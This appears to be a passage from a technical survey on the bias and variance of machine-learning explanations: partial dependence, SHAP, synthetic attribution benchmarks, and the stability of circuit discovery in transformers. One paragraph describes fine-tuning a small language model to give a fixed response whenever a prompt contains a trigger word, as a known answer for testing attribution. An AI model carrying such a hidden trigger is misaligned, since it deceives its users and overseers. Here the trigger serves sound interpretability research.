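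Partial dependence at a high value of $x_1$ averages predictions over all values of $x_2$, half of which are negative. With a correlation of 0.9, rows that combine a high $x_1$ with a negative $x_2$ almost never occur. A sample of 1,000 rows contains on average about 0.01 rows with $x_1$ above 1.5 and $x_2$ below 0, and a sample of 8,000 contains about 0.1. A sample would need around 70,000 rows to contain one on average. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 8,000 therefore adds many rows where the model already had plenty of data, but almost none with the rare combinations that partial dependence averages over.

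XGBoost still predicts a value for these combinations, and a tree uses the average outcome of the leaf the point falls into. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -1$, the true value is 0.5. If the tree splits the rows mainly on $x_1$, the point shares a leaf with rows where both features are near 2 and the outcome is about 7. Accumulated local effects mostly avoid such points.

A learner can extrapolate well if its form happens to suit the true function. The tuned additive model, which fits a smooth surface to each pair of features, had a mean squared error of 0.0089 for the same partial dependence curve with 1,250 rows and 0.0020 with 10,000. The true function is a smooth quadratic, and the fitted surface apparently continued correctly into the empty corners. The training data could not confirm this, and the same model would have been wrong there if the true function had behaved differently in those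 corners.

The overfitted additive model's partial dependence became less accurate with more data. Its variance for $x_1$ rose from 0.096 to 0.229, presumably because the fitted surfaces varied more in the corners of the feature space that had no data. The model improved greatly where there were data, and the error of its accumulated local effects fell from 0.028 to 0.002.

Heiß and colleagues chose model settings separately for each sample size, so these comparisons reflect more than the change in size. The overfitted additive model with 10,000 rows may have had much looser settings than the one with 1,250, which could explain its higher variance. Retuning may also explain why the variance of tuned XGBoost fell to a third instead of an eighth, since a larger sample usually makes a more flexible model worthwhile, as in the tree example. The validation sample also grew, from 250 to 2,000 rows,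 which especially helps accumulated local effects by filling empty intervals. However, the bias of accumulated local effects for $x_1$ also fell on training rows, from about 0.09 to 0.05, even though empty intervals are rare there at either size.

Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained random forests, XGBoost and neural networks on 50,000 and 500,000 rows from 12 kinds of function. They tuned each learner once per function and sample size, then used those settings for ten replicates. Both the bias and the variance of partial dependence generally fell with the larger sample, though much larger samples do not always remove the bias.

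An exception came from a function with independent features and a yes-or-no outcome. One feature had a quadratic effect, which XGBoost and the neural network recovered. The random forest flattened it severely, even with ten times as much data. Because the features were independent, correlation cannot be the cause. Liu and colleagues suggest elsewhere in their paper that tuning had left the forests' trees too shallow. If so, that setting kept the bias from shrinking as the sample grew. In other functions, correlations of 0.25 and 0.5 made the forests' curves flatter, and the larger sample did not necessarily correct this.

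### Spurious predictors

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Study becomes insight*, varied the sample size in smaller steps, using an ecology problem. They simulated a world map of about 64,000 cells in which the number of species depended on temperature, rainfall and fire frequency. Temperature had a hump-shaped effect with a weight of 0.6, rainfall an S-shaped effect with a weight of 0.3, and fire frequency a falling S-shaped effect with a weight of 0.1. Two more variables had no effect, but at least one of them correlated with the real causes. They trained random forests and boosted trees on random samples of 100 to 5,500 cells, with 100 samples at each size and the same model settings throughout.

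When the models included the two spurious variables, larger samples made the importance scores less variable but not consistently more accurate, and the effect curves barely improved. Removing the spurious variables helped much more. In one example, the agreement between the partial dependence curve and the true curve rose from 0.5 to 0.8 for temperature, from 0.7 to 0.9 for rainfall and from 0 to 0.8 for fire. Once those variables were removed, larger samples also helped, up to about 2,000 cells. Sample size also affected the three-dimensional plots of joint effects. With 1,000 cells, the plots showed fire increasing the number of species in cold places, but in a model trained on 5,500 cells, fire had almost no effect there.

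The fixed settings may partly explain why spurious variables cancelled out the benefit of more data. A random forest that tries only some of the features at each split continues to use the spurious ones as substitutes, however many cells it is trained on. The results do not show that the same would happen with a learner retuned at each sample size.

Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares only the order of the heights along two curves. A curve with the right shape but half the true height gets a perfect score, so tau cannot detect the kind of bias in the ridge example. On the flat parts of an S-shaped curve, tiny wiggles change the order and lower the score. So although this score levels off at 2,000 cells, the squared error may not.

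The rank correlation measure may also explain why partial dependence did better than accumulated local effects in this study, unlike in the correlated process of Heiß and colleagues. The true function has no interactions, so both methods have the same true curve up to a constant. But accumulated local effects computed from tree models are often jagged, which greatly lowers the rank correlation.

The target for the importance scores is also doubtful. Yu and colleagues compared the scores with the weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, but permutation importance based on squared error depends on the squares of the weights. If the three components varied equally and independently, the correct shares would be 78%, 20% and 2%. Yu and colleagues report that conditional permutation importance overstates the importance of temperature and understates that of the other two components. A correct method would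 show the same pattern when compared with the weights, and more data would increase its apparent error by bringing its scores closer to the correct shares.

*Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) tests a method that supplements complete records from one site with incomplete records from others. Here too, returns diminished, with the benefit growing more slowly beyond about 1,000 records per additional site. With 100 complete records, the method's correction overfitted and its estimates got worse, while 200 were enough for a consistent improvement. Thresholds like 1,000 or 2,000 depend on the noise, the function and the learner, so they are not general minimum sample sizes.

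### When rows are not independent

The number of rows can overstate how much information a dataset contains. Cho, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Person-by-Item Responses using Person- and Item-Level Predictors via Random Forests*, simulated tests in which every person answers every question. The chance of a correct answer depended on a decision tree that used seven of 16 predictors, and on a random ability for each person and a random difficulty for each question. The small dataset had 1,000 answers from 100 people and 10 questions, and the larger one had 12,000 answers from 400 people and 30 questions. They fitted a random forest combined with a statistical model of the random differences between people and between questions, and scored the explanations by their rank correlation with the true values over 1,000 replications.

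Scores were generally better with larger samples, weaker correlations between predictors, and smaller random differences. In the small dataset with moderately correlated predictors (about 0.4) and small random differences, the scores were 0.64 for feature importance and 0.60 for partial dependence. With large random differences, both were nearly zero. A plain random forest, which ignores the random differences, did worse overall.

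Cho and colleagues generated a separate true tree for each sample size, so the design does not isolate the effect of size. One tree may have been easier to recover than the other. The larger dataset also has both more people and more questions, which do not contribute equally. When the random differences are large, abilities have a variance of 2.8 on the model's scale, and the chance element in each answer adds 3.3. If question difficulty is known, the average of a person's answers has a variance of 6.1 with one question and still 2.9 with 30. For learning how a characteristic of the people affects the outcome, 30 answers from one person are therefore worth only about two answers from different people. Experiments on sample size with such data should vary the number of people and the number of questions separately.

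### Plotting the error against sample size

To see what limits an explanation, an experimenter can plot squared bias, model variance and estimation variance against the number of training rows on log-log axes. A quantity that falls as $1/n$ appears as a straight line with a slope of −1, and one that does not shrink appears as a horizontal line. In the ridge example, the variance has a slope close to −1 in large samples, the squared bias has a slope close to −2, and the lines cross at 2,500 rows.

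She might use 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 training rows and run the nested design at each size. The explanation sample should stay large and the same size throughout, so that only the training data change. The horizontal axis should give the number of rows each model is trained on, which can differ from the size of the dataset, as it does with a validation split. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) tests a two-step method in which one model predicts the outcome and a second learns the SHAP values. At each sample size, the experiment compares training each model on half of the labelled data with training both on all of it.

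| Pattern in the plot | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Model variance is largest and falls steadily | Noise in the training data | Add training rows or average several models |
| Squared bias is largest and falls steeply | Regularisation that matters less as the data grow | Add training rows or regularise less |
| Squared bias is largest and nearly flat | Rigid settings, missing feature combinations or the wrong estimand | Change the learner, the method or the target |
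| Estimation variance is largest | Too few explanation rows | Add explanation rows |

Heiß and colleagues tested tuned XGBoost on the correlated data at two sample sizes. Between them, the squared bias of partial dependence has a log-log slope of −0.24 against sample size, so halving that bias would take about 18 times as much data. For accumulated local effects, the slope is −0.96, so halving the squared bias would take about twice as much data. These estimates are rough because two points cannot show whether the log-log relationship is linear, and the settings changed between them. They still suggest that changing the method would help more than collecting more data.

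Detecting the bias takes more replicates at larger sample sizes when the bias falls faster than the scatter between replicates, as it does in the ridge example. There, the experimenter needs $16n/\lambda^2$ replicates for the bias to be four times its Monte Carlo standard error, which is 32 for 4,950 rows and 320 for 49,950. With too few replicates, the estimated squared bias falls only about as fast as the variance, although the true squared bias falls faster. Subtracting the variance divided by the number of replicates, as described earlier, removes this distortion on average.

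The same plot would be useful for tabular foundation models, whose pretrained weights do not change with the analyst's data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses these models to compute the explanation. If one such model supplies the predictions and another the conditional averages, the number of rows affects the error through both models. An experimenter could separate the two effects by varying the number of rows given to one model while giving the other a large fixed sample.

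An analyst with a single real dataset can draw part of the plot by training on random subsets of different sizes. She cannot measure the bias this way, but she can see whether the average curve moves as the subsets grow. In the first ridge example, the average slope would rise from 0.5 with 50 rows to 0.9 with 450, which would clearly show that the smaller samples gave biased results. She learns much less if the average stays the same, because the bias may not depend on sample size. With the penalty that grows in proportion to the data, the biased average slope would be 0.5 at every size.

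## Building known answers into neural networks and their data

So far, every true function has had a few named inputs, and an experimenter could change one and calculate the effect. This is much harder with images, time series and text. The third column of a patient table always contains age, but the same pixel shows part of a bird in one photograph and part of the sky in the next. A curve of the average prediction against that pixel's brightness would be almost flat even for a perfect bird classifier. Explanations therefore usually cover one image, series or text at a time, and score each pixel, time step or word by how much the prediction depends on it. Calculating the right score requires knowing what the data would be without that part, but a photograph does not show what is behind a wing, and deleting "not" from a sentence changes its meaning.

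Researchers use two substitutes for a known function. They can plant the relevant signal at a recorded place in artificial data and check whether the explanation points there. They can also control the network itself, by setting its weights by hand or training it to follow a known procedure.

### Signals at known places

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a software package that builds each time series as a sum, $x = n + f$. The background $n$ might be random noise or a seasonal pattern. The signal $f$ depends on the class and is zero outside a window that the package records. In Baer's example, each series has 100 time steps and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The signal is a smooth pulse in one class and a burst of oscillation in the other, and it occupies a window of 30 steps at a random position.

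The package scores explanations by how well they match the window. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the window, and the pointing game checks only whether the step with the highest attribution is inside it. Random attributions would score about 0.3 on both in this example. Neither score measures whether each step gets the right amount of attribution. An explanation that puts all its attribution on one step inside the window gets a perfect score on both, even if the network uses the entire pulse. A network might also recognise the pulse by its peak alone. A correct explanation would then give most of the window no attribution, which would lower its result on scores that require attribution across the whole window.

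Baer also states the assumption behind such tests: if the planted signal is the only difference between the classes and the model is accurate, the model probably uses that signal. An accidental difference breaks this assumption. Standardising the data, as the example does, could create one if each series were standardised separately. A pulse raises the mean of a series and an oscillation does not, so the background could reveal the class. With a pulse that adds 0.4 to the mean, subtracting the mean and rescaling would leave the average background about 0.3 below zero, and this level would vary by only about 0.05 between series. A network could then classify well without using the window.

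The package trains no models, so it has no results on bias or variance. But it makes replicates easy, because users can generate a new training set of any size by changing two settings.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses synthetic images to test class activation maps, which are heat maps that combine a network's internal activations to show which regions raised the score for a class. The six classes are circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, with random colours, sizes, angles and positions. The backgrounds come from *Where's Waldo?* pictures, with different pictures for training and testing. Four kinds of network reached about 99% accuracy, and the experimenters used cosine similarity to compare the maps from ten attribution methods with the true shapes. This score has the same weakness as the window scores, because a map that evenly marks only a quarter of the shape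 scores 0.5 even if the network uses just that quarter.

The test graded the scores that researchers use when they have no true answer. One popular score, Average Drop, hides everything that the map does not highlight and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map that highlights the whole image gets a perfect score because nothing is hidden. Of all the scores tested, Average Drop correlated least with similarity to the true shapes. ARCC, a new score that combines the effect of altering important and unimportant pixels with the map's stability and compactness, correlated most. The reported spread is across the four kinds of network, none of which was trained more than once, so the test cannot separate a learner's bias from its variance.

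### Removing parts and recording the change

The framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues provides known answers for how much each part of an image matters, as well as where the important parts are. It builds on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails, wings and bodies. The drawing program can remove a wing cleanly by drawing what was behind it. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network has already seen images of this kind. A part's true importance is how much the network's output drops when that part is removed.

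Miró-Nicolau and colleagues converted the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, and then to time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point on the outline. Their tabular task, described earlier, lowers one feature by a small step instead. They scored nine methods by similarity, which adds up the overlap between the true and the computed shares of importance, so that 1 is perfect. These are the results for six of them:

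| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | not tested | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |

The gradient does nearly perfectly on tabular data largely because the true answer there is defined as the change in output over a step of 0.01, which is almost exactly the gradient times 0.01. On the silhouettes, the ranking of methods depends on the score used. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, had the lowest similarity but by far the best result, 0.93, on a score that only measures whether important pixels rank above randomly chosen ones. LIME first divides the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background but does not ensure that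 it assigns importance to the right part of the bird.

They trained one model for each type of data. The standard deviations they report, such as 0.43 for integrated gradients on silhouettes, measure variation between test cases, not between training runs. The true answer comes from the trained model, so the learner's bias and variance are not part of the score. Retraining would show only whether a method's error depends on the particular network. The tabular task also provides little evidence about scarce data. Three features with 101 levels each allow about 1.03 million combinations, and the dataset had about 4 million rows, so the network had probably seen nearly every possible input.

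### Networks built by hand

Lee and colleagues set their networks' weights themselves. Two units that output $\max(0, z)$, a common type in neural networks, can reproduce a straight line exactly, because $wx = w\max(0,x) - w\max(0,-x)$. A network made of such pairs computes a weighted sum with known weights, so each feature contributes exactly $wx$ relative to a baseline of zero. Other networks in their collection contain an interaction, in which a yes-or-no feature changes another feature's weight, or a cancellation, in which one feature switches off another's effect.

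For comparison, they trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on 2,600 rows from each task. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions, averaged over five trials, first for the hand-built network and then for the trained one.

| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000, 0.003 | 0.000, 0.084 | 0.175, 0.060 |
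| Shapley value sampling | 0.000, 0.001 | 0.073, 0.074 | 0.055, 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000, 0.002 | 0.128, 0.131 | 0.470, 0.574 |

In the interaction task, Shapley value sampling had almost the same error on both networks. Most of this error probably comes from a mismatch of definitions, since Shapley values split an interaction between the two features involved. Integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path from the baseline to the input, were exact for the hand-built network but not for the trained one. Along this path, the yes-or-no feature takes values between 0 and 1, and the training data contained no such values.

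The cancellation task shows that building networks by hand is risky, because the same known behaviour can be easy or hard to explain depending on how the network implements it. Integrated gradients did worse on the hand-built network. In that network, the cancellation pushes the hidden units into the range where their output is always zero, so their slopes are also zero and both features lose credit. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, which would weaken this effect.

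Exact answers also help find programming errors. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network, should have had an error near zero on a task with irrelevant inputs, but its error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the widely used library Captum applied to the wrong output. After they corrected it, the error was zero.

The five trials used different random initialisations, so this benchmark retrains its models. But the published results give only the average error per trial and its spread, which is not enough to separate bias from variance. The errors also vary for the hand-built networks, which are not trained, so the trials must differ in something else, such as the weights or the data.

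Their image experiment also used five seeds. When backgrounds were unrelated to the class, a convolutional network, which detects local patterns, put about 95% of its attribution inside the shape. A vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, put about 70% there. When certain backgrounds usually appeared with certain classes, the convolutional network's share fell to about 50%, with a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points. This spread appears to be across seeds, which would mean that some of the trained networks relied on the background much more than others.

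For text, they fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They made two versions, an ordinary one and one that responded to the trigger more reliably. When they measured attribution by deleting words one at a time, the trigger word received 8% of it in the ordinary version and 100% in the more reliable one. They report the spread across prompts but did not repeat the fine-tuning, so we can't tell how typical either version is.

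### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

Many researchers want to explain how a network works internally, not only how it uses its inputs. They look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks that process each word separately. The program Tracr can convert simple algorithms directly into transformer weights, but most of these weights are zero, unlike those of trained networks.

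In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train more realistic networks to follow such algorithms. Suppose the algorithm first computes $s = x_1 + x_2$ and then outputs $s + x_3$, and the experimenter assigns $s$ to one attention head. For the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. For the input (5, 5, 0), $s$ is 10. If she runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces that head's activation with the one from (5, 5, 0), the output should be 10 + 3 = 13. Training penalises any other result. A second penalty applies if swapping the activation of a component outside the circuit changes the output. Without this penalty, the network can compute part of the answer outside the circuit and still pass every other check.

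The collection has 86 networks, including one for a language task. Gupta and colleagues trained 16 of them until the networks passed all checks on validation data, then used them to compare five methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, beat a method that learns which components to switch off ($p \approx 0.0004$). Earlier work on circuits identified by hand had not settled which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching, a fast approximation based on gradients, did poorly, but a version using integrated gradients came close to ACDC.

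These comparisons measure real errors because the circuits are known. But with one network per task, they cannot show whether a method that misses a head would miss it in every retrained network or only in this one.

### Finding circuits as a statistical estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks. The tasks were to complete sentences like "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" with the right name, to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and to name a later year than the one in the prompt.

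Méloux and colleagues define the estimand for each connection as its average effect over all prompts of the relevant kind. To measure the effect on one prompt, they replace the signal in that connection with the signal from an altered prompt and record the change in output. A discovery method estimates these effects, averages them over a dataset and builds a circuit from the connections that pass some selection rule. The researchers repeated this procedure on 100 bootstrap samples of the original prompts and compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

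| What changed | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same general source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections.

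Bootstrap samples changed the circuits more than entirely new prompts did. This is odd, because for a simple average both should cause about the same variation if the datasets are equally large. Méloux and colleagues think the result suggests that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes of wording, but the rows are not fully comparable because the verb task had no paraphrased version.

Part of the instability comes from the selection step. Each connection is either kept or dropped, so small errors in the scores can change the circuit, mostly by adding or removing connections near the cut-off. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Suppose a connection's true average effect is 2% above the cut-off. With 100 prompts, the measured average has a standard error of about 5%, so the connection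 enters the circuit in about 66% of datasets. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, and the connection would then enter the circuit in fewer than 58% of datasets.

Changing the method had larger effects. For the instruction-tuned Llama, one variant's circuit for the name task had an overlap of 0.071 with the median circuit of the seven variants tried, and another's circuit for the year task had an overlap of 0.086. These circuits were very small. The first pair had nine and six connections and shared one, and the second pair had ten and 28 and shared three. Even if all ten had been among the 28, the overlap would have been only 0.36. The nine-connection circuit also disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so it was a poor account of the task regardless of its overlap.

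### Why stability cannot reveal bias

Since nobody knows the true circuits in these models, the study measures variance and sensitivity to the method but not bias. The difference is easy to see for a single component. Let $c$ be 1 if it belongs to the true circuit and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the share of replicates in which the method includes it. The chance of an error is

$$(p-c)^2 + p(1-p),$$

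where the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. If a method finds a true component in 90% of replicates, the terms are 0.01 and 0.09. If it finds the component in only 10%, they are 0.81 and 0.09. Two replicates agree about this component 82% of the time in both cases, so their agreement does not show whether the method nearly always finds it or nearly always misses it.

Disagreement between methods is slightly more informative. If two methods estimate the same quantity and would still give different results with unlimited prompts, at least one of them is biased. But some of the variants that Méloux and colleagues compared replace signals in different ways, so they estimate different quantities and could all be right.

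The bootstrap also leaves the language model fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the circuits would change if someone retrained GPT-2 small. The prompts it resamples correspond to the explanation sample in a tabular test, so the variation is estimation variance, with the limits described earlier for resampling one dataset. Méloux and colleagues note that the instability is consistent with several different circuits explaining a behaviour equally well, but could also come from too few prompts or from the approximations. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

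### Cases where repeated runs agree

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, found much less variation with a method that learns a ranking of components. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the top $k$ components and replaces the others' activations with those from an altered input. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original output as well as possible. They scored the rankings by how well the model performs as it keeps a growing share of components. Over three seeds and 12 combinations of task and model, the average score was 2.03, with a standard deviation of 0.038.

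Averaging over the 12 combinations hides some variation. Nine had standard deviations of 0.031 or less, but the hardest set of science questions with Llama-3.1-8B had one of 0.426. One seed scored 2.99 there, so the other two averaged about 2.3. The seeds affected only how the ranking was learned, not the language model. Similar scores do not guarantee similar rankings, because different sets of components could preserve the output equally well. The result therefore does not contradict the low overlaps that Méloux and colleagues found.

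Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, obtained agreement on the components themselves. They run a discovery method on many random subsets of the examples and decide on each component by majority vote across the resulting circuits. They leave a component undecided if it has no clear majority either way. If each run deletes each example with probability $q$, then a run omits all $r$ changed examples with probability at least $q^r$, so the changes can shift a component's share of the vote by at most $1 - q^r$. With $q = 0.9$ and a required share of 95%, a component keeps its majority after any five changes to the dataset. They also compared circuits across random seeds and report that the circuits produced by the vote are highly stable in structure.

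Some of this agreement follows from the procedure, which leaves out components that vary between runs. A component that the base method wrongly includes in every run would still be kept. Anani and colleagues have indirect evidence that voting removes errors, since their circuits were smaller and more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. But voting on a fixed network cannot show what would happen after retraining.

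Circuits can contain different connections and still function similarly, so low overlap can also exaggerate their differences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from Pythia language models under different input conditions and tested each circuit on the other conditions. Most kept more than 88% of their accuracy, even with a strict cut-off that made the circuits smaller. Routine stability checks are becoming easier, and the toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) rediscovers each circuit on three resampled datasets by default. This gives only three pairs to compare, which is enough to notice severe instability but too few to measure it well.

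### What a full test would need

To separate bias from variance, an experiment needs a known mechanism, many independently trained networks and several training set sizes. None of the studies above has all three, but their tools would make such an experiment possible.

For simple time series, the experimenter can even recover a true function. Take Baer's construction with independent normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, equally common classes, equally likely positions and no standardisation. If $g_{c,p}$ is the pattern of class $c$ at position $p$, the exact log odds of class 1 are

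$$\log\sum_p e^{(x\cdot g_{1,p} - \|g_{1,p}\|^2/2)/\sigma^2} - \log\sum_p e^{(x\cdot g_{0,p} - \|g_{0,p}\|^2/2)/\sigma^2}.$$

A researcher can apply an attribution method to this formula and to networks trained on, say, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 series, with at least 30 fresh training sets at each size. If she explains the same test series every time and saves the score for each time step, she can calculate the bias and variance of the attributions in the usual way. This design shows whether ordinary training finds the planted signal and how much data it needs.

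For circuits, she could train many networks on one of the InterpBench algorithms, using new data and a new seed each time. She could then search for the circuit in each network with several sets of prompts. All the networks would contain the same circuit by design, so any difference between the circuits found would be an error. In ordinary networks, such a difference could be a real one between training runs. She would have to check every network on many fresh inputs, because a network trained on too few examples might follow the algorithm only on those examples. She should also vary the number of prompts separately from the number of training examples.

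Gupta and colleagues trained most of their networks in one to eight hours each on a single graphics processor. At that rate, training thirty networks at each of three sizes would take roughly 90 to 720 hours, compared with at most 736 hours for *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Because the training forces the network to follow the algorithm, this experiment would measure the discovery method's errors but not whether a network would have learned the algorithm on its own.
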